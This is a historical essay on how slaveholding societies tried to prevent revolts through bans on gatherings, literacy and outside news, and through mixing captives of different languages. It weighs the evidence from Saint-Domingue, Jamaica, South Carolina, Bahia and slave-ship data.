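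Accounts differ on whether the gathering was secret. Céligny Ardouin, a Haitian politician and historian writing in 1841, said it was. *Bois Caïman and the Romance of Revolutionary Vodou* (2014), an essay on how the story of the revolt grew, calls it a public gathering of the "slave elites" from a hundred plantations. If the essay is right, nobody had to evade the ban, because the authorities were letting privileged enslaved people break it.

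Historians also disagree about what the meeting accomplished. According to the encyclopedia article *1791 slave rebellion*, David Geggus believes those present decided on revolt after a discussion, whereas Laurent Dubois believes they came to finish plans they had already made. The difference matters for judging the ban, because a patrol that broke up the meeting might have prevented or at least delayed the revolt if Geggus is right. If Dubois is right, the organizers had already reached one another and could probably have met again the next Sunday.

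A second gathering, the ceremony at Bois Caïman, is far more famous and much harder to reconstruct. Empire and American Religion's *Early accounts of the Bois Caïman ceremony* (2026) translates two of the earliest accounts. One is by Antoine Dalmas, a French physician on the plantation the rebels attacked first, who wrote it in 1793 and 1794 after fleeing to the United States. He claimed to summarize what captives told an official the day after the attack. In his version, a very large crowd met in uncultivated woodland on the Choiseul estate, sacrificed a black pig, drank its blood and kept its hairs as charms.

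Ardouin wrote half a century after the event, perhaps from the memories of Paul Ali, who had taken part in the revolt. He put the forest on the Lenormand estate and included a priestess. In his account, Boukman Dutty, one of the revolt's first leaders, knelt and swore to lead it, and the others then knelt and swore to obey him. Dalmas mentions neither the priestess nor the oaths. Many Haitians now regard Cécile Fatiman as the priestess, but her name entered the story only in the twentieth century, when her grandson told a historian about her.

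Both writers despised the ceremony they described. Dalmas had lost his place in the colony to the rebels, and Ardouin belonged to a freeborn elite that looked down on African religion. Few historians conclude from this that no ceremony took place. Brown University's *The August 1791 Slave Revolt* notes that historians still debate the nature and timing of both gatherings. Fick dates the ceremony to August 21, while *The Haitian Revolution Timeline* dates it to August 14 and merges it with the planning meeting.

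The planning meeting is enough to judge whether the ban worked. The ceremony would also matter if the oath Ardouin describes was real, because swearing an oath aloud together creates common knowledge. But the evidence for the oath comes from the later account, so it is weak evidence that the rebels used a ceremony in this way.

In the first two weeks of the revolt, the rebels destroyed hundreds of sugar plantations and more than a thousand coffee estates, according to Mapping the Haitian Revolution's *Revolt on the Northern Plain*. EHNE's *An Organized Revolt?*, an article in an online encyclopedia of European history, attributes the revolt's rapid spread mainly to divisions among white colonists. Royalists and supporters of the French Revolution accused one another of stirring up the enslaved population, and the rebels found allies among priests, free people of color and rival factions.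 According to the article, these divisions are a much better explanation than a secret conspiracy, although the leaders did consult one another.

That explanation helps explain the timing. People had held large gatherings in the north for decades without a revolt on this scale, so the gatherings alone cannot explain why one began in 1791. But a division among colonists does not explain how people on a hundred plantations agreed on which night to rise, and the Code Noir did not stop them from doing so.

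### Jamaica, 1831 to 1832

In Jamaica, the organizers used a religious network whose members worshipped openly. Sam Sharpe, an enslaved domestic servant in Montego Bay, was well known as a Baptist deacon and preacher. He was the chief organizer of a plan for enslaved people to stop work after the Christmas holiday of 1831, according to *Slave Rebellions in the Caribbean Hasten the End of Slavery*, a book chapter that draws on Mary Turner's history of the missions. Many believed the king had already freed them.

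A strike suited people whom the law kept apart. On the day it began, nobody had to travel, carry a weapon or wait for a drum signal. People only had to stay away from the fields when the holiday ended, and everyone knew when that was. The danger was that people on one estate would stop work while those on neighboring estates went back, leaving a few hundred strikers to face the militia alone. A preacher who could reach several congregations was well placed to persuade each that the others would hold out.

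About 150 people had also prepared to fight, secretly forming a "Black Regiment" with some fifty guns. Shortly before Christmas, an officer named James Grignon ordered the whipping of a woman on an estate near Montego Bay. When constables arrived to punish those who protested, the estate's people took the constables' pistols and went into the woods. This gave white residents some warning. On the evening of December 27, rebels set fire to the great house and sugar works at Kensington estate, and a clergyman counted sixteen fires in the neighborhood the next day.

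The Black Regiment fought the militia on December 28 and forced it back to Montego Bay. Its commander died in the fight, and Robert Gardner took over. Gardner came from Greenwich, an estate that had long been a center of preaching by the Native Baptists, Black congregations that ran their own worship. Greenwich became one of the rebels' headquarters, and companies on other estates guarded their boundaries under Gardner's authority. More than 20,000 people took part in the revolt, which lasted about two weeks before British troops and the militia crushed it. The rebels killed fourteen white people. More than 300 rebels died in the fighting, and the authorities executed about 300 others soon afterward.

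It is hard to establish how much of the planning took place in chapels. *Slave Rebellions in the Caribbean Hasten the End of Slavery* describes no particular meeting at which people agreed to the strike. The evidence for the chapels' role is that Sharpe preached, that Greenwich was a center of preaching and that white settlers blamed the churches. Settlers called the revolt the "Baptist War," and in February white mobs, some including magistrates, destroyed chapels all over the island. Their opinion is the weakest evidence, because many of them disliked the missionaries and had reason to blame outsiders for what enslaved people had decided for themselves. Sharpe's position and Gardner's base are better evidence, and together they make it likely that worship gave the organizers both contacts and trust.

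### Why slaveholders left room for meetings

In all three places, rebels used time or gatherings that slaveholders had allowed, some of them for religious reasons. The Code Noir banned gatherings of people enslaved on different plantations, but it also banned work on Sundays and Catholic holidays and required owners to bury baptized people in consecrated ground. People who died unbaptized had to be buried at night in a nearby field, so the law created a reason to be in a field after dark. Nearly half of the Africans brought to Saint-Domingue died within five years, as Eddins notes, or about one in eight each year. At that rate, an estate with a hundred recent arrivals would have had a funeral roughly every month.

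South Carolina's act had the same conflict, because it tried to prevent revolt both by giving enslaved people free time and by policing what they did with it. Legislators named Sunday as especially dangerous, yet they fined anyone who made enslaved people work that day £5 for each person. They also limited the working day to fifteen hours in summer and fourteen in winter, complaining that owners left people too little time for "natural rest." These rules were partly meant to reduce unrest, since exhausted and brutalized people might rebel too.

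Towns also relied on markets for food. In South Carolina, enslaved people with the right ticket could sell fruit, fish and vegetables in Charleston. In Saint-Domingue, people from across the northern plain came to the weekly market at Cap Français, where they could trade food and talk to people from other estates. A government that closed these markets would have had to find another way to supply its towns.

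Slaveholders also had private reasons to let meetings go on. Marie Catherine Kingué, an enslaved midwife and healer, attracted followers in several northern parishes of Saint-Domingue in the 1780s. Neighboring planters complained that her ceremonies caused disorder, and an anonymous letter writer suggested in 1785 that she had gathered a hundred men and urged them to prepare a revolt. Her owner, Belhumeur, promised to reprimand her but did nothing. He was apparently paying her a monthly fee to identify poisoners and cure their victims. The complainants did not trust the rural police to seize her, because many of the police revered her.

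Belhumeur's neighbors had a collective action problem of their own. A slaveholder who ignored the ban could gain a contented workforce, a skilled healer or a cheap supply of vegetables, while the whole district bore the risk of a revolt, so every owner would have liked the others to enforce it. The fines of £10 and 300 livres, and the Code Noir's rule that a permissive owner must compensate his neighbors, were meant to give each owner a reason to enforce it himself. Such fines worked only if somebody was willing to report another slaveholder and a court was willing to punish him.

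### Did the bans keep meetings small?

Defenders of the bans could reply that a history of successful plots will naturally show openings, and that most people never got as far as a plot. About 20 people started the Stono revolt, and probably about 25 started the one in New York. If the bans kept mainland gatherings to that size, they left rebels too few to hold out against a militia. The Marmelade meetings also fit this view. A neighboring planter broke up one meeting, officials executed an organizer, and the others had to hide.

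Even in Saint-Domingue, the people who would carry out the revolt did not all meet to plan it. The August 14 meeting brought together 200 people from about a hundred plantations, roughly two from each, who then had to tell the rest at home. Each time the plan was repeated, it could leak or someone could get the date wrong. Dalmas dated the first attack, on the manager of an estate called La Gossette, to August 20, two days before the general rising. The 1816 revolt in Barbados also started early. If everyone had heard the date together, they might have made fewer such mistakes, so the bans may have made revolts less orderly even where they failed to prevent them.

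Small meetings do not prove that the bans made planning harder, because conspirators had other reasons to meet in small groups. A large meeting attracts attention and includes more people who might talk, so sending one or two trusted people from each estate is a sensible way to plan a revolt even where crowds are legal. Mainland plantations were also smaller, which would have kept many gatherings small under any law. The police also left alone the 2,000 people who danced in Cap Français on holidays, and those people did not start a revolt there in 1785. The bans probably did make planning harder for some people.

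### South Carolina after 1740

South Carolina offers the strongest evidence that the bans worked. Its act stayed in force until 1865, and the state never again had a revolt as large as Stono. But some accounts mention further uprisings there in the next two years. The act also took effect alongside so many other changes that the effect of its clauses on gatherings is hard to isolate.

Colonists fought and executed the rebels, set severed heads on stakes along the roads, and sold some survivors to the West Indies. White men began carrying arms to church under the law passed before the revolt. The assembly halted the import of enslaved people through Charleston for ten years, and when the trade resumed, planters bought fewer people from the region they blamed for Stono. The 1740 act also required a white person to live on every plantation and set penalties for some forms of cruelty.

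Chance is another explanation. The colony had existed for nearly seventy years before Stono without a revolt of that size. If such revolts happened at random, once every seventy years on average, and the new law had no effect, the colony would still have about a 37 percent chance of getting through the next seventy years without one.

Denmark Vesey's case is evidence against the bans' effectiveness. In 1822, when the act had been in force for 82 years, Charleston officials executed Vesey and others for a conspiracy that they believed had spread widely in the city and surrounding countryside. Historians dispute how much of the conspiracy was real, but the officials clearly did not believe that their ban on meetings had kept people apart.

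## Bans on writing, reading and outside news

Slaveholding governments also tried to control what enslaved people could learn from people they never met. Legislators banned writing because anyone who could write could produce passes and letters. Later, some of them banned reading too, because people who could read could learn of printed arguments against slavery. Governments also detained people who might carry news by word of mouth, especially Black sailors.

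### Writing and reading in the colonies

Colonial Americans learned to read and to write at different ages and for different reasons. According to Monaghan, children started reading at about three, usually from Christian texts and often with a woman as teacher, because Protestants thought that reading the Bible helped to save the soul. They learned to write at about seven, if at all, from a trained man, and adults considered writing a business skill. A pious slaveholder could therefore want enslaved people to read but see no reason for them to write.

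South Carolina's 1740 act followed this division by banning writing but not reading. The fine for teaching an enslaved person to write or employing one as a scribe was £100, the same as the act's fine for putting out an enslaved person's eye. The only reason the legislators gave, according to the University of New Brunswick transcript, was that writing "may be attended with great inconveniences."

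Three years later an Anglican clergyman, Alexander Garden, opened a school for enslaved people in Charleston, which was legal because its pupils learned only to read. An English missionary society bought two enslaved teenagers, Harry and Andrew, to teach there. By 1746 the school had seventy students, fifteen of them adults who came at night. Harry kept it going until 1768. Georgia copied South Carolina's clause in 1755 and later extended it to reading handwriting, so enslaved people could still be taught to read the printed Bible but not letters. Virginia had no literacy ban in the colonial period, according to Our American Revolution's *African American Education*. A school in Williamsburg taught 25 to 30 Black children at a time from 1760 to 1774.

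Writing allowed an enslaved man in Virginia to send a joint complaint across the Atlantic in 1723 without leaving home. He wrote to the Bishop of London on behalf of himself and others, asking him to release them from bondage and to have their children taught to read the Bible. He needed five weeks of snatched time to finish the letter, and he withheld his name because he expected their owners to hang them if the owners found out. The letter reached the bishop by way of Jamaica.

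Letters were of limited use to conspirators. A messenger caught by a patrol could deny a spoken message much more easily than a letter in his pocket. Readers of a letter passed from hand to hand also learn little about who else has read it, so letters are a poor way to create common knowledge. The ban on writing probably did more to prevent forged passes than to stop plots, because people planning a revolt already had good reason not to put their plans in writing.

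### Walker's *Appeal* and the laws that followed

After 1800, legislators also began to restrict schooling. South Carolina banned meetings of enslaved people for "mental instruction" after dark or behind closed doors. In 1819 Virginia declared any school for enslaved people an unlawful assembly, at any hour. In 1820 South Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against hostile printed matter. Anyone who brought in or circulated papers meant to stir up enslaved people faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to a year in prison. Monaghan finds that as late as 1827 no state had banned private reading lessons outright, but ANCHOR, an online history of North Carolina, dates that state's first ban to 1818.

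In the fall of 1829 David Walker, a Black dealer in secondhand clothes in Boston, published his *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World* at his own expense. Walker had been born free in North Carolina. He used Exodus and the Declaration of Independence to condemn slaveholders, and he disputed what Thomas Jefferson had written about the supposed inferiority of Africans. He thought slaveholders knew they depended on keeping Black people ignorant. The very idea of educating Black people, he wrote, "scares our cruel oppressors almost to death."

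Black sailors carried Walker's *Appeal* south, sewn into their clothes, as Coleman recounts for History.com. Sixty copies reached Savannah, and others reached Richmond, New Orleans and at least five towns in North Carolina. Walker asked people who could not read it to "get some one to read it to them."

Georgia's legislature responded on December 22, 1829, with a single act covering sailors, papers and teaching. The preamble, in a newspaper text held by Georgia Historic Newspapers, called for quarantining ships with Black crew members to keep those sailors from communicating with Black Georgians. Other clauses punished people who circulated papers likely to cause disaffection. Section 11, printed separately in a second newspaper in the same collection, banned teaching any Black person, enslaved or free, to read "either written or printed characters," without the earlier exception for the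 printed Bible.

The British home secretary, Robert Peel, told the House of Commons in February 1830 that the quarantine lasted forty days, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. The Irish politician Daniel O'Connell objected that Georgia was treating British subjects who were not white as "a sort of pestilential objects."

Other states followed within five years. The table lists the bans on teaching as Monaghan describes them. Alabama's fines come from Zulick's *Slave Laws Relating to Speech and Assembly*.

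| State and date | Teaching that the law banned | Penalty for white teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, December 1829 | Reading or writing, to any Black person | Fine of up to $500, possible jail |
| Louisiana, 1830 | Reading or writing, to enslaved people | One to twelve months in jail |
| North Carolina, 1830 | Reading or writing, to enslaved people | Fine of $100 to $200, or jail |
| Virginia, April 1831 | Schools for free Black people; paid lessons for enslaved people | Fine of $10 to $100 for paid lessons |
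| Alabama, 1831–32 | Spelling, reading or writing, to any Black person | Fine of $250 to $500 |
| South Carolina, 1834 | Reading or writing, to enslaved people; schools for any Black person | Fine of up to $100 and six months in jail |

North Carolina's legislators stated their purpose most clearly. In the law, which ANCHOR reprints, they declared that teaching enslaved people to read and write tended to "excite dissatisfaction in their minds" and so to produce insurrection. They exempted arithmetic, which was useful at work and harder to use for making arguments. An enslaved person who taught another to read or write faced 39 lashes. A companion law, described by the Equal Justice Initiative, punished people who brought in publications likely to inspire resistance with a whipping and a year in prison for a first offense, and death for a second.

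Virginia passed its law on April 7, 1831, more than four months before Nat Turner's revolt. That was too little time to test the law, though the Zinn Education Project's *April 7, 1831* cites the revolt as evidence that such laws failed. Turner had learned to read as a child, and a ban on teaching cannot remove a skill people already have. Such a law needs perhaps a generation to work, and the Civil War began thirty years after Virginia's passed. The revolt also does not show that legislators were right to fear the *Appeal*, because, as Coleman notes, nobody has proved that Turner read it.

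At least one southern judge came to think the laws unnecessary. Mormonr's *South Carolina forbids teaching slaves to read* quotes John Belton O'Neall of South Carolina, who in 1848 blamed the 1834 act on "a feverish state of excitement" that outsiders had caused. He wrote that the excitement had passed and that he hoped the state would repeal the act and every law like it.

### States without a ban

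Kentucky never outlawed teaching enslaved people to read, according to Explore Kentucky History's *Slavery Laws in Old Kentucky*. Monaghan names Florida, Maryland and Mississippi as other states without a ban. She also lists Missouri, but its legislature prohibited schools for Black people in 1847. Teaching Legal History reproduces that act in *An Act respecting slaves, free negroes and mulattoes*.

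Large revolts were so rare on the mainland that comparing states with and without literacy laws can't show much about whether the laws prevented revolts. If the laws did, states without them should have had more revolts, but none of the seven revolts and conspiracies on Genovese's list took place in Kentucky, Florida, Maryland or Mississippi, which had no such laws. After Turner's revolt, Genovese's list has none in states with bans either.

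The states also differed less in practice than in law. In Baltimore in the 1820s, Hugh Auld told his wife that teaching the young Frederick Douglass to read was illegal, although Maryland had no such law. Monaghan finds that enslaved people everywhere believed that teaching them to read was illegal, and slaveholders encouraged that belief. Whatever the law, an owner could forbid lessons and whip anyone who took them. The historian Janet Cornelius, whose 1991 book first examined these laws closely, found that legal bans were less widespread than people commonly think but punishments for learning were brutal and pervasive.

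Courts seldom tried white teachers. The best-known defendant was Margaret Douglass, whom a Virginia court convicted in the 1850s because she and her daughter had taught free Black children. The jury fined her one dollar. The judge then unexpectedly sent her to jail for a month, as the Zinn Education Project recounts. He justified the law by citing Turner's revolt and the abolitionist pamphlets that "Northern fanatics" were mailing.

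A law that courts rarely enforce can still change what people do. *To Read or Not to Read* (Ortiz, 2022), a master's thesis on the memories of formerly enslaved people, describes a mistress who stopped teaching an enslaved person to read when her son told her it was illegal. Other white people taught enslaved people despite the law. Robert Glenn recalled that a slaveholder's son about his own age secretly taught him and gave him books and papers. One Texas slaveholder had some of the people he enslaved taught so they could keep cotton records.

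Ortiz also doubts that fear of revolt was the usual reason for white hostility to Black readers. He thinks many slaveholders saw any book in an enslaved person's hands as an affront to their own standing. If he is right, most of the whippings for reading would have happened even without Walker or the laws.

### How many enslaved people could read

Historians usually estimate that 5 to 10 percent of enslaved people in the South could read, though Monaghan calls such estimates "a guess at best." W. E. B. Du Bois put the figure at about 5 percent and Carter Woodson at about 10. Neither had a count to work from, because the census takers of 1850 and 1860 asked only about the literacy of free people.

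The evidence for estimates of literacy among enslaved people comes mainly from advertisements for fugitives, remarks by white observers, and the recollections of people who had been enslaved. Monaghan cites a study of 2,661 fugitives whose owners advertised for them in North Carolina between 1775 and 1840. The owners described only 99 of them, or 3.7 percent, as able to write their own passes. This figure leaves out people who could read but not write, and those who had hidden their skill from their owners.

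The largest set of recollections comes from interviews a federal agency conducted in the 1930s. Ortiz argues that people seldom forget whether they could read or how they learned. He concedes that some may have told white interviewers what they wanted to hear, though he found most of the people interviewed frank. Their age is a bigger problem, because someone who was 85 in 1937 was only about 13 when the Civil War ended. Many could therefore describe only what they had learned as children.

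Even a reliable figure for 1860 would show little about the laws' effect without equally reliable figures for 1829 and for states that had no ban. Most enslaved people also lacked time, books and a willing teacher. Most of the people in the interviews Ortiz read had never tried to learn.

<br>

The share of readers matters less than it seems, because one person can read aloud to many. If readers were spread evenly and made up 10 percent of enslaved people, about 88 percent of groups of twenty would include at least one. Twenty is Genovese's figure for the average holding in the Old South. If the laws had cut the share to 5 percent, 64 percent of such groups would still include a reader. Readers were more common in towns and in slaveholders' houses than in the fields, so many rural groups probably had none, but people from those groups went to town and talked to people who lived there.

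### Writing in the Malê revolt

The revolt in Salvador, the capital of Bahia in Brazil, in January 1835 was more closely connected with writing than any other in the Americas. Many Africans there were Muslims, whom Brazilians called Malês, and some had learned in West Africa to write Arabic, which hardly any white official could read. According to João José Reis's *Slave Rebellion in Brazil* (1993), the standard history of the revolt, enslaved and freed teachers held lessons in people's lodgings, where students copied out prayers and verses from the Qur'an.

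The organizers planned the revolt for dawn on Sunday, January 25, near the end of Ramadan and on a Catholic feast day that drew many white residents to the outskirts. Informers revealed the plan the night before. A patrol searching houses found about sixty men, who rushed out fighting several hours early. Reis estimates that as many as 600 people took part, twice Genovese's figure. Some rebels attacked the city jail, where the authorities were holding Pacífico Licutan, a popular Muslim teacher, because his owner was in debt. Soldiers and police crushed the revolt before morning, and more than seventy Africans died.

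Afterward the police collected Arabic papers from the rebels' homes and from the bodies of the dead, who had worn some of them as amulets. Albino, an enslaved Hausa man, translated several for the investigators. He said one gave the rebels' route through the city and another assured people that no harm would come to them. If his translations were correct, the organizers had put orders in writing and relied on the police being unable to read them.

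Scholars who translated the surviving papers in the twentieth century found mostly Qur'anic verses, prayers and writing exercises, so there is little evidence of written orders. There is better evidence that writing helped the revolt indirectly. Lessons gave people a reason to meet regularly and made the teachers known and trusted among men who had different owners. The amulets may have made rebels more willing to fight, because many wearers believed the words protected them. In Granovetter's terms, such a belief would lower a person's threshold for joining.

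But Islam and a common language also united the rebels. Most of them spoke Yoruba and could have planned the revolt aloud. Writing also put them at risk, because the police treated possession of Arabic papers as a sign of guilt, which helped them find people who might otherwise have escaped arrest.

A ban like South Carolina's of 1740 would have done little in Salvador. It relied on fining people who could pay £100, but the teachers in Salvador were Africans, many of them enslaved. North Carolina's 1830 law did cover enslaved teachers, but to enforce a law like that in Salvador, someone would still have had to discover the lessons.

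### News that came by sea

Enslaved people could get most news without reading, because it arrived by word of mouth. In *The Common Wind* (2018), the historian Julius Scott traces how sailors, deserters, market women and fugitives carried news between the ports of the Caribbean and the mainland in the age of the Haitian Revolution. Ships employed many Black seamen, free and enslaved, who spent days ashore while crews loaded and unloaded cargo. They talked to dockworkers, who talked to people bringing produce in from the country. Within about a month of the August 1791 rising in Saint-Domingue, an official in Jamaica reported that enslaved people there had composed songs about it.

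He added that he had heard of no sign of revolt. Jamaica had a large garrison and an alert colonial government, and its next major slave revolt came forty years later. The songs are good evidence that news got through and that news alone was not enough to cause a revolt.

South Carolina's legislators tried to stop such conversations in December 1822, a few months after the executions of Denmark Vesey and others. Vesey had been to sea, and witnesses had told the court that one of the accused, Monday Gell, wrote to the president of Haiti and gave the letter to a Black ship's cook. Whether or not this was true, the legislators evidently believed that sailors were a danger. The new law required sheriffs to take every free Black sailor off an arriving ship and jail him until it left. The captain had to pay for the sailor's keep, and if he failed to pay and left the sailor behind, the state could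 sell the sailor into slavery.

In 1823 US Supreme Court Justice William Johnson judged South Carolina's law for jailing Black sailors unconstitutional in the case of Henry Elkison, a British sailor from Jamaica. But he concluded that he had no power to order Elkison's release, and the state went on jailing sailors. According to Michael Schoeppner's *Moral Contagion* (2019), eight southern states passed laws against Black seamen between 1822 and 1857.

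These laws were easier to enforce than a literacy ban, because officials knew when a ship had arrived and could count its crew. But they did not cover every source of outside news and writing. In March 1830, Charleston police arrested Edward Smith, a white sailor from Boston who had been handing out copies of Walker's *Appeal* on the waterfront. The 1822 law did not apply to white sailors, so the state imprisoned him for a year under its 1820 law on seditious papers. Officials could not jail every white sailor without closing the port, and they could not stop slaveholders from discussing the news in front of enslaved servants.

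### The rumor of the king's decree

Many revolts followed false news. Klooster (2014), in *Slave revolts, royal justice, and a ubiquitous rumor*, examined uprisings in Portuguese, Spanish, British, French and Dutch colonies, in cities and mines as well as on plantations. He found that the rebels had often heard that a king, usually in Europe but sometimes in Africa, had decreed their freedom, and that local officials and slaveholders were hiding the decree. This rumor was circulating as early as the 1660s and became more common after 1789, when real news of revolution and antislavery campaigns fed it. People usually invented or revived it locally.

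Such a rumor could help people coordinate. Rebels who believed it were claiming a freedom they thought was already theirs, and they could expect their neighbors to feel the same. They could also hope that the king's soldiers would stay out of the fight, which would make even people who expected the local militia to fight them more willing to join.

Rumors often began with something in print, and a few people who could read were enough to spread them. At the planning meeting of August 14, 1791, in Saint-Domingue, a man reportedly read out a statement that the king and the National Assembly had granted enslaved people three free days a week and abolished the whip. No such decree existed, but everyone at the meeting heard the statement together and could repeat it at home.

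After the 1816 revolt in Barbados, a prisoner named Robert, from Simmons plantation, told investigators that Nanny Grigg, from the same estate, had said she could read and had seen in the newspapers that everyone would be free on New Year's Day. When the day passed, she said they would have to fight for it, as people had in Saint-Domingue. Robert had reason to blame somebody else, but his account fits what other people on the island believed about the bill for registering enslaved people. A similar rumor preceded the 1831 revolt in Jamaica.

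A literacy ban is badly suited to stopping a story like this. Planters complained about the bill loudly and in public, so people who could not read had plenty of chances to hear about it. Someone who could read could have looked for the decree in a newspaper and failed to find it. The bans may even have helped false rumors survive by keeping people from checking what they heard, although no source shows that this happened in a particular revolt.

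### What the literacy laws could slow

Spoken news was enough to start a revolt. The largest revolt in the Americas began in a colony where very few enslaved people could read, and a plan to rise on a given night is short enough to remember without writing it down. Some legislators seem to have recognized this. According to ANCHOR, North Carolina forbade Black people to preach wherever enslaved people from different families had gathered, a year after its ban on teaching. Missouri's act of 1847 required a law officer to attend any service that a Black preacher led.

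The claim that the laws slowed political argument is harder to dismiss. Rumors change as people repeat them, and Walker's case against Jefferson was too long to pass on in a conversation at a well. In print, readers in Savannah and Richmond could have read the same argument in the same words and known that people elsewhere were reading it too. That would have helped a movement intended to last for years, whose members need to agree on aims as well as a date to act.

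The leaders of plots offer some support for this view, since Gabriel, Vesey and Turner could all read. If one enslaved person in ten could read, the chance that three people picked at random could all read is one in a thousand. But these leaders were not a random sample. Gabriel was a blacksmith and Vesey a free carpenter, and men in such trades were more likely to read, and also to travel, earn money and know people on other estates. Reading may have helped to make them leaders, or it may only have been more common among men in their position.

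If the laws did slow such an argument, the bans on papers probably mattered more than the bans on teaching. A ban on teaching could only reduce the number of readers over decades, while seizing pamphlets immediately kept them from both readers and those who would have heard them read aloud. In July 1835 a mob in Charleston broke into the post office and burned sacks of abolitionist mail, and southern postmasters then refused to deliver more. The people those pamphlets might have reached could still learn that there were abolitionists in the North, since slaveholders talked about them a great deal that summer, but they were much less likely to hear what the abolitionists had written.

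## Mixing people of different languages and origins

Legislators who banned writing assumed that enslaved people could already talk to one another. An older idea was to bring together people who shared no language. On an estate where ten people speak five languages, two to each language, someone with a plan can explain it directly to only one other person. Everyone else needs an interpreter, who may mistranslate the plan or reveal it. A speech to a crowd also creates less common knowledge, because listeners can't tell who else understood it. People whose homelands had fought each other might refuse to take a risk together even if they could talk.

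### Advice from Greece and Rome

In the *Laws*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato advised owners to keep enslaved people of different nations and to treat them properly, mostly for the owners' own sake. He pointed to the frequent revolts in Messenia and to trouble in cities that kept many enslaved people who spoke the same language. Messenia was a poor example. Sparta had conquered the Messenians and made them farm what had been their own land, so they had a homeland, families and large numbers as well as a shared language.

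In the *Politics*, Aristotle wanted the farm workers of his ideal city to be slaves who did not all come from one people and were not high-spirited, so that they would work well and not revolt. A treatise on household management attributed to him, excerpted in Harland's *Europeans, Asians, and Greeks* (2024), also advises against keeping many slaves of the same origin. It recommends offering freedom as a prize and treating wives and children as pledges of good service.

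The Roman landowner Varro, whose treatise appears in *Roman Farm Management* (1918), gave the same advice because he feared that people from the same nation would quarrel, whereas Plato feared that they would get on too well. None of these writers compared mixed households with unmixed ones.

### Ligon's explanation for Barbados

Richard Ligon's *A True & Exact History of the Island of Barbados* (1657) applied the idea to a sugar colony. Ligon had lived on the island from 1647 to 1650 and helped to manage a plantation. He believed that enslaved Africans outnumbered the white Christians by more than two to one, and he wondered why the Africans had not killed the Christians and taken the island. He thought there were three reasons: planters never let them touch weapons, the militia's musters and gunfire terrified them, and they came from places as far apart as the Gambia and Angola, so that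 "one of them understands not another" (National Humanities Center text).

Ligon had the numbers roughly backward. When he left, the island had about 30,000 Europeans and 12,800 Africans, so language barriers aren't needed to explain why there was no revolt. One of his own stories also weakens his explanation. An enslaved man named Sambo asked him why a compass needle moved and whether it was alive, followed much of the answer, and then asked to become a Christian. Ligon mentions no interpreter. If Sambo knew enough English for that conversation, he could also talk about other things with any African who had learned as much.

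Twenty-five years after Ligon left, when Africans had become the majority, the conspiracy of 1675 spread across many estates. A London pamphlet of 1676 blamed it on "Coromantees," the English name for people from the Gold Coast, now the coast of Ghana. If the pamphlet was right, planters had not mixed people enough to stop a large group from one region working together.

### What Marcum and Skarbek found

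Slave ships provide more systematic evidence. Marcum and Skarbek used data on 5,946 transatlantic voyages from 1750 to 1775. They treated revolt on board as a collective action problem and argued that captives should have found it easier to solve when there were fewer of them, fewer were men, and more shared an origin.

The voyage data supported the first two expectations. Revolts were more common on ships with fewer captives and on ships with fewer men. PsyPost, a psychology news site, also lists the claim about origin among the study's findings, but in the passage it quotes, Marcum and Skarbek say they argue for that claim from "historical and archival materials." The statistics therefore don't directly support the idea that mixing people prevented revolts.

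A small group can act more readily for two reasons. Each additional fighter matters more among ten than among two hundred, and in a small group everyone can see who is hanging back. Marcum and Skarbek emphasize the second reason. A larger group could overpower a crew more easily, but only if its members joined the fight. On a ship commanded by a Captain Hope, six or seven captives seized the gunpowder store and held the vessel for several hours, but the others did not support them and the crew won.

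Even very small groups sometimes revolted. In 1795 Abijah Potter, captain of the *Liberty* from Providence, Rhode Island, let the first six people he had bought walk freely on deck. They killed him and a mate with an ax, according to USA Today Network's *Shipboard revolt*.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Ships with fewer men usually carried a larger share of women and children, whom crews treated differently. *The Costs of Coercion* (Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson, 2001) also found more revolts on less crowded ships and on ships carrying women and children as well as men. It attributes the revolts on mixed ships to access to weapons. Crews thought women were docile, restrained them less and often housed them near the arms store. On the French ship *Virginie*, women housed in the weapons compartment secretly passed weapons to the men. If this was common, ships with fewer men had more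 revolts because more captives could move around, whether or not free riding was also a problem.

The frequency of revolts also varied greatly with the region a ship sailed from. Upper Guinea, the coast from Senegal southward, supplied about 10 percent of captives but accounted for 40 percent of revolts. The Congo basin and Angola supplied nearly half of all captives but accounted for only 10 percent of revolts. Per captive, revolts were therefore roughly twenty times as common among people from Upper Guinea as among people from the Congo basin and Angola. Traders usually tried to avoid buying in Upper Guinea but came to depend on it between 1751 and 1775, when war disrupted other markets. Those are almost exactly the years Marcum and Skarbek studied. If ships from Upper Guinea also carried fewer people than average, small ships would have had more revolts even if size itself had no effect.

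Historians disagree about how much the captives' region of origin mattered. Marcum and Skarbek think conditions peculiar to parts of Africa mattered less than the captives' ability to overcome the collective action problem. In *Shipboard Revolts, African Authority, and the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (2004), by contrast, David Richardson argues that the differences between coasts came from the politics and economies of the regions that supplied captives, and that poor management on board cannot explain them. In an earlier article, summarized in Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery*, he suggested that growing demand after 1750 had broken down political order in Senegambia, the northern part of Upper Guinea, and that local rulers may then have begun selling people whom custom had protected from sale. Comparing large and small ships from the same stretch of coast would best separate the two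 explanations.

The regional figures also give some reason to doubt that mixing languages prevented revolts. Upper Guinea was one of the most linguistically varied parts of the African coast, while many captives from the Congo and Angola spoke closely related languages. If a shared language had been decisive, revolts should have been more common on ships from Angola than on ships from Upper Guinea, but they were not. This suggests that other things mattered more, though the regional pattern does not show what happened on a particular ship, since a captain in Upper Guinea might have bought a whole shipload of captives from one town.

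Ships with a recorded revolt had not set out with unusually small crews. In an early version of the database of slaving voyages, they had one crew member at departure for every 9.7 captives they later landed, compared with one for every 11.7 on other ships. But owners who expected trouble hired more men, sometimes doubling the crew, so a large crew can also be a sign of a dangerous route.

The number of healthy sailors on board at the time probably mattered more. In 1704 captives revolted on the *Eagle Galley* while it lay in an African river. The ship held about four hundred captives and had no more than ten white men fit for duty. Others were dead or sick, and twelve had gone ashore, mostly to fetch wood. Voyages with a recorded revolt lost an average of 9.4 crew members, compared with 7.1 on other voyages where at least one crew member died, but that comparison is hard to interpret because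 the rebels killed some of the sailors.

Part of the result could also have arisen because revolts reduced the number of captives aboard, rather than because smaller groups were more likely to revolt. Almost two thirds of revolts took place in African waters, while ships were loading or taking on supplies. A revolt at that stage could leave a ship with fewer captives, because some died or escaped and the captain might leave before buying more.

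### How often captives revolted

Published estimates of how often captives revolted range from about 2 percent of voyages (PsyPost) to nearly one in ten between 1698 and 1807 (cited in Buckwalter 2009, *A Master's Care and Dilligence Should Never be Over*). The lower figure matches a count of incidents in surviving records, and the higher one is an estimate that allows for missing records.

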